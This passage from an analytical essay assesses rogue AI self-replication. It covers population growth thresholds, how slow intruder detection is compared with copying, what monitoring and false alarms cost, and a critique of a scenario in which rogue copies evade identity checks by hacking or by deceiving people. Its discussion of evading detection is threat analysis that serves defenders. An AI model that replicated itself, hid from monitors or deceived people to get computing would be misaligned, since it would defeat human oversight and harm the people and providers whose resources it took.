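But isolated groups cannot pool their work. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a population of cooperating copies grows only if it exceeds 463. A thousand copies working together would therefore grow in number, but they would shrink if split into ten isolated groups of 100. Cheaper computing might weaken this trade-off. In the earlier extension of their model, a 1.3-fold fall in running costs reduced the critical size to 93, so each group of 100 could grow by itself.

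Companies detect intruders more slowly than an AI can copy itself. Each new copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant quoted in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Ten days is enough time for at least 240 rounds of copying, but a population that doubled each round would run out of suitable machines first. A shortage of machines may therefore protect the world better than current detection does.

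Replication leaves traces such as large file transfers and unusual GPU activity. Lawful AI companies produce similar activity every day, so these signs are clearer on a home network or an office server than in a data centre full of AI models.

### Does cheaper AI help defenders as much?

Defenders can buy the same cheap inference and could use it to read server logs, check suspicious accounts and look for security flaws. There seems to be no published figure for the cost of finding rogue copies this way, but the earlier example of an agent's bill allows a rough guess.

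After 50 turns, that agent's history was 110,000 tokens long, and the run had cost about 18 cents with caching. Monitoring it by having the same model read the finished history once, at the full input price, would cost about 3.3 cents. Checking every session would add about 18% to the cost of inference, and checking one in ten would add about 2%. The cost of the run and the cost of the check would both fall in proportion to the price of tokens.

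False alarms may cost a provider more than running the monitor does. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to rogue copies, and its monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 10,089 accounts, and fewer than 1% of them would be rogue. Cheaper tokens do not reduce the cost of having staff review 10,000 customers, or of losing those whose accounts are closed by mistake. But they could let the provider afford a slower second check of the flagged accounts. If that check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, only about 181 accounts would remain flagged, 81 of them rogue.

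Lower prices also let attackers do more with the same budget, but with diminishing returns. Crawley and Tanaka cite AISI tests in which the number of attack steps agents completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens they used. If that pattern holds, cutting the price from $1 to 10 cents would add about as many steps on a fixed budget as cutting it from 10 cents to 1 cent. If defenders' searches for flaws scale similarly, a price cut alone may not give either side much of an advantage.

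Other differences between defenders and rogue copies could matter more than price. Defenders can use newer models and have far more chips, but the owners of old television boxes and neglected servers may never install the defenders' fixes. Cheaper AI would help defenders least on these machines, which are also the easiest for a rogue population to seize.

Defenders might not have to improve enormously to shrink a population that covers its own running costs. In the earlier example, copies lasted about a year on average, and a 1.3-fold fall in running costs made a shrinking population grow. If the same cheaper inference helped defenders cut the average lifetime to less than about 5.3 months, the population would shrink instead. The same improvement would do little against copies that could replace themselves within an hour.

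### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The best-known attempt to quantify a large rogue population is Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), an alternative version of the AI 2027 scenario. In his scenario, a company releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model in mid-2026. Some people run it carelessly, and others send out copies with cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. The table adds the cost of running each population at the illustrative $1 an hour.

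| Date in the scenario | Rogue copies | Yearly running cost at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | About 100,000 | $876 million |
| Early 2027 | About 1 million | $8.8 billion |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million | $14.9 billion |

Ånestrand uses "saturation" to mean the point where various bottlenecks make further increases difficult. This is close to K under Liebig's law, although Ånestrand does not say in the scenario's main text which bottleneck comes first. The population has not reached saturation in November 2026. Its growth then slows, from tenfold in a few months to 1.7-fold by the middle of 2027, as expected near a limit.

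The tenfold rise happens as the weights of Agent-2, a fictional leading model, leak and this stronger model replaces most of the existing copies. Cheaper computing does not cause it. In the story, governments also make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. This slows the population's growth but doesn't stop it, because many copies get round the checks by hacking or by paying or deceiving people.

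A reader suggested that the effects might be larger, and Ånestrand replied that Agent-2 was too big for the population to exceed a few million copies. The chip forecast, which implies a stock equivalent to about 62 million H100s by mid-2027, makes this plausible. If eight H100s could run only five copies, three million copies would need almost 8% of that stock, which would be very hard to rent or steal unnoticed. Serving software that doubled the number of copies per chip would roughly double the maximum population, unless accounts, income or detection became the tighter limit.

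The first of these dates can now be checked against the public record, which to mid-October 2026 contains no self-sustaining rogue population, let alone one approaching 100,000 copies. Part of the gap could come from differing definitions, because Ånestrand counts agents that still follow people's instructions and send them money. A fifth of his November population consists of cyberwarfare agents that started with state resources, and any that still worked for a government would not be rogue in the sense used here.

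Definitions cannot explain most of the difference, and secrecy probably cannot either. Running 100,000 copies at $1 an hour would cost about $876 million a year, nearly as much as the $893 million Americans reported losing to AI-related scams in 2025. Somebody would very likely have noticed the missing money or the computing. A few hundred copies would be much easier to miss, since one stolen key at METR could have paid for more than a thousand for three weeks.
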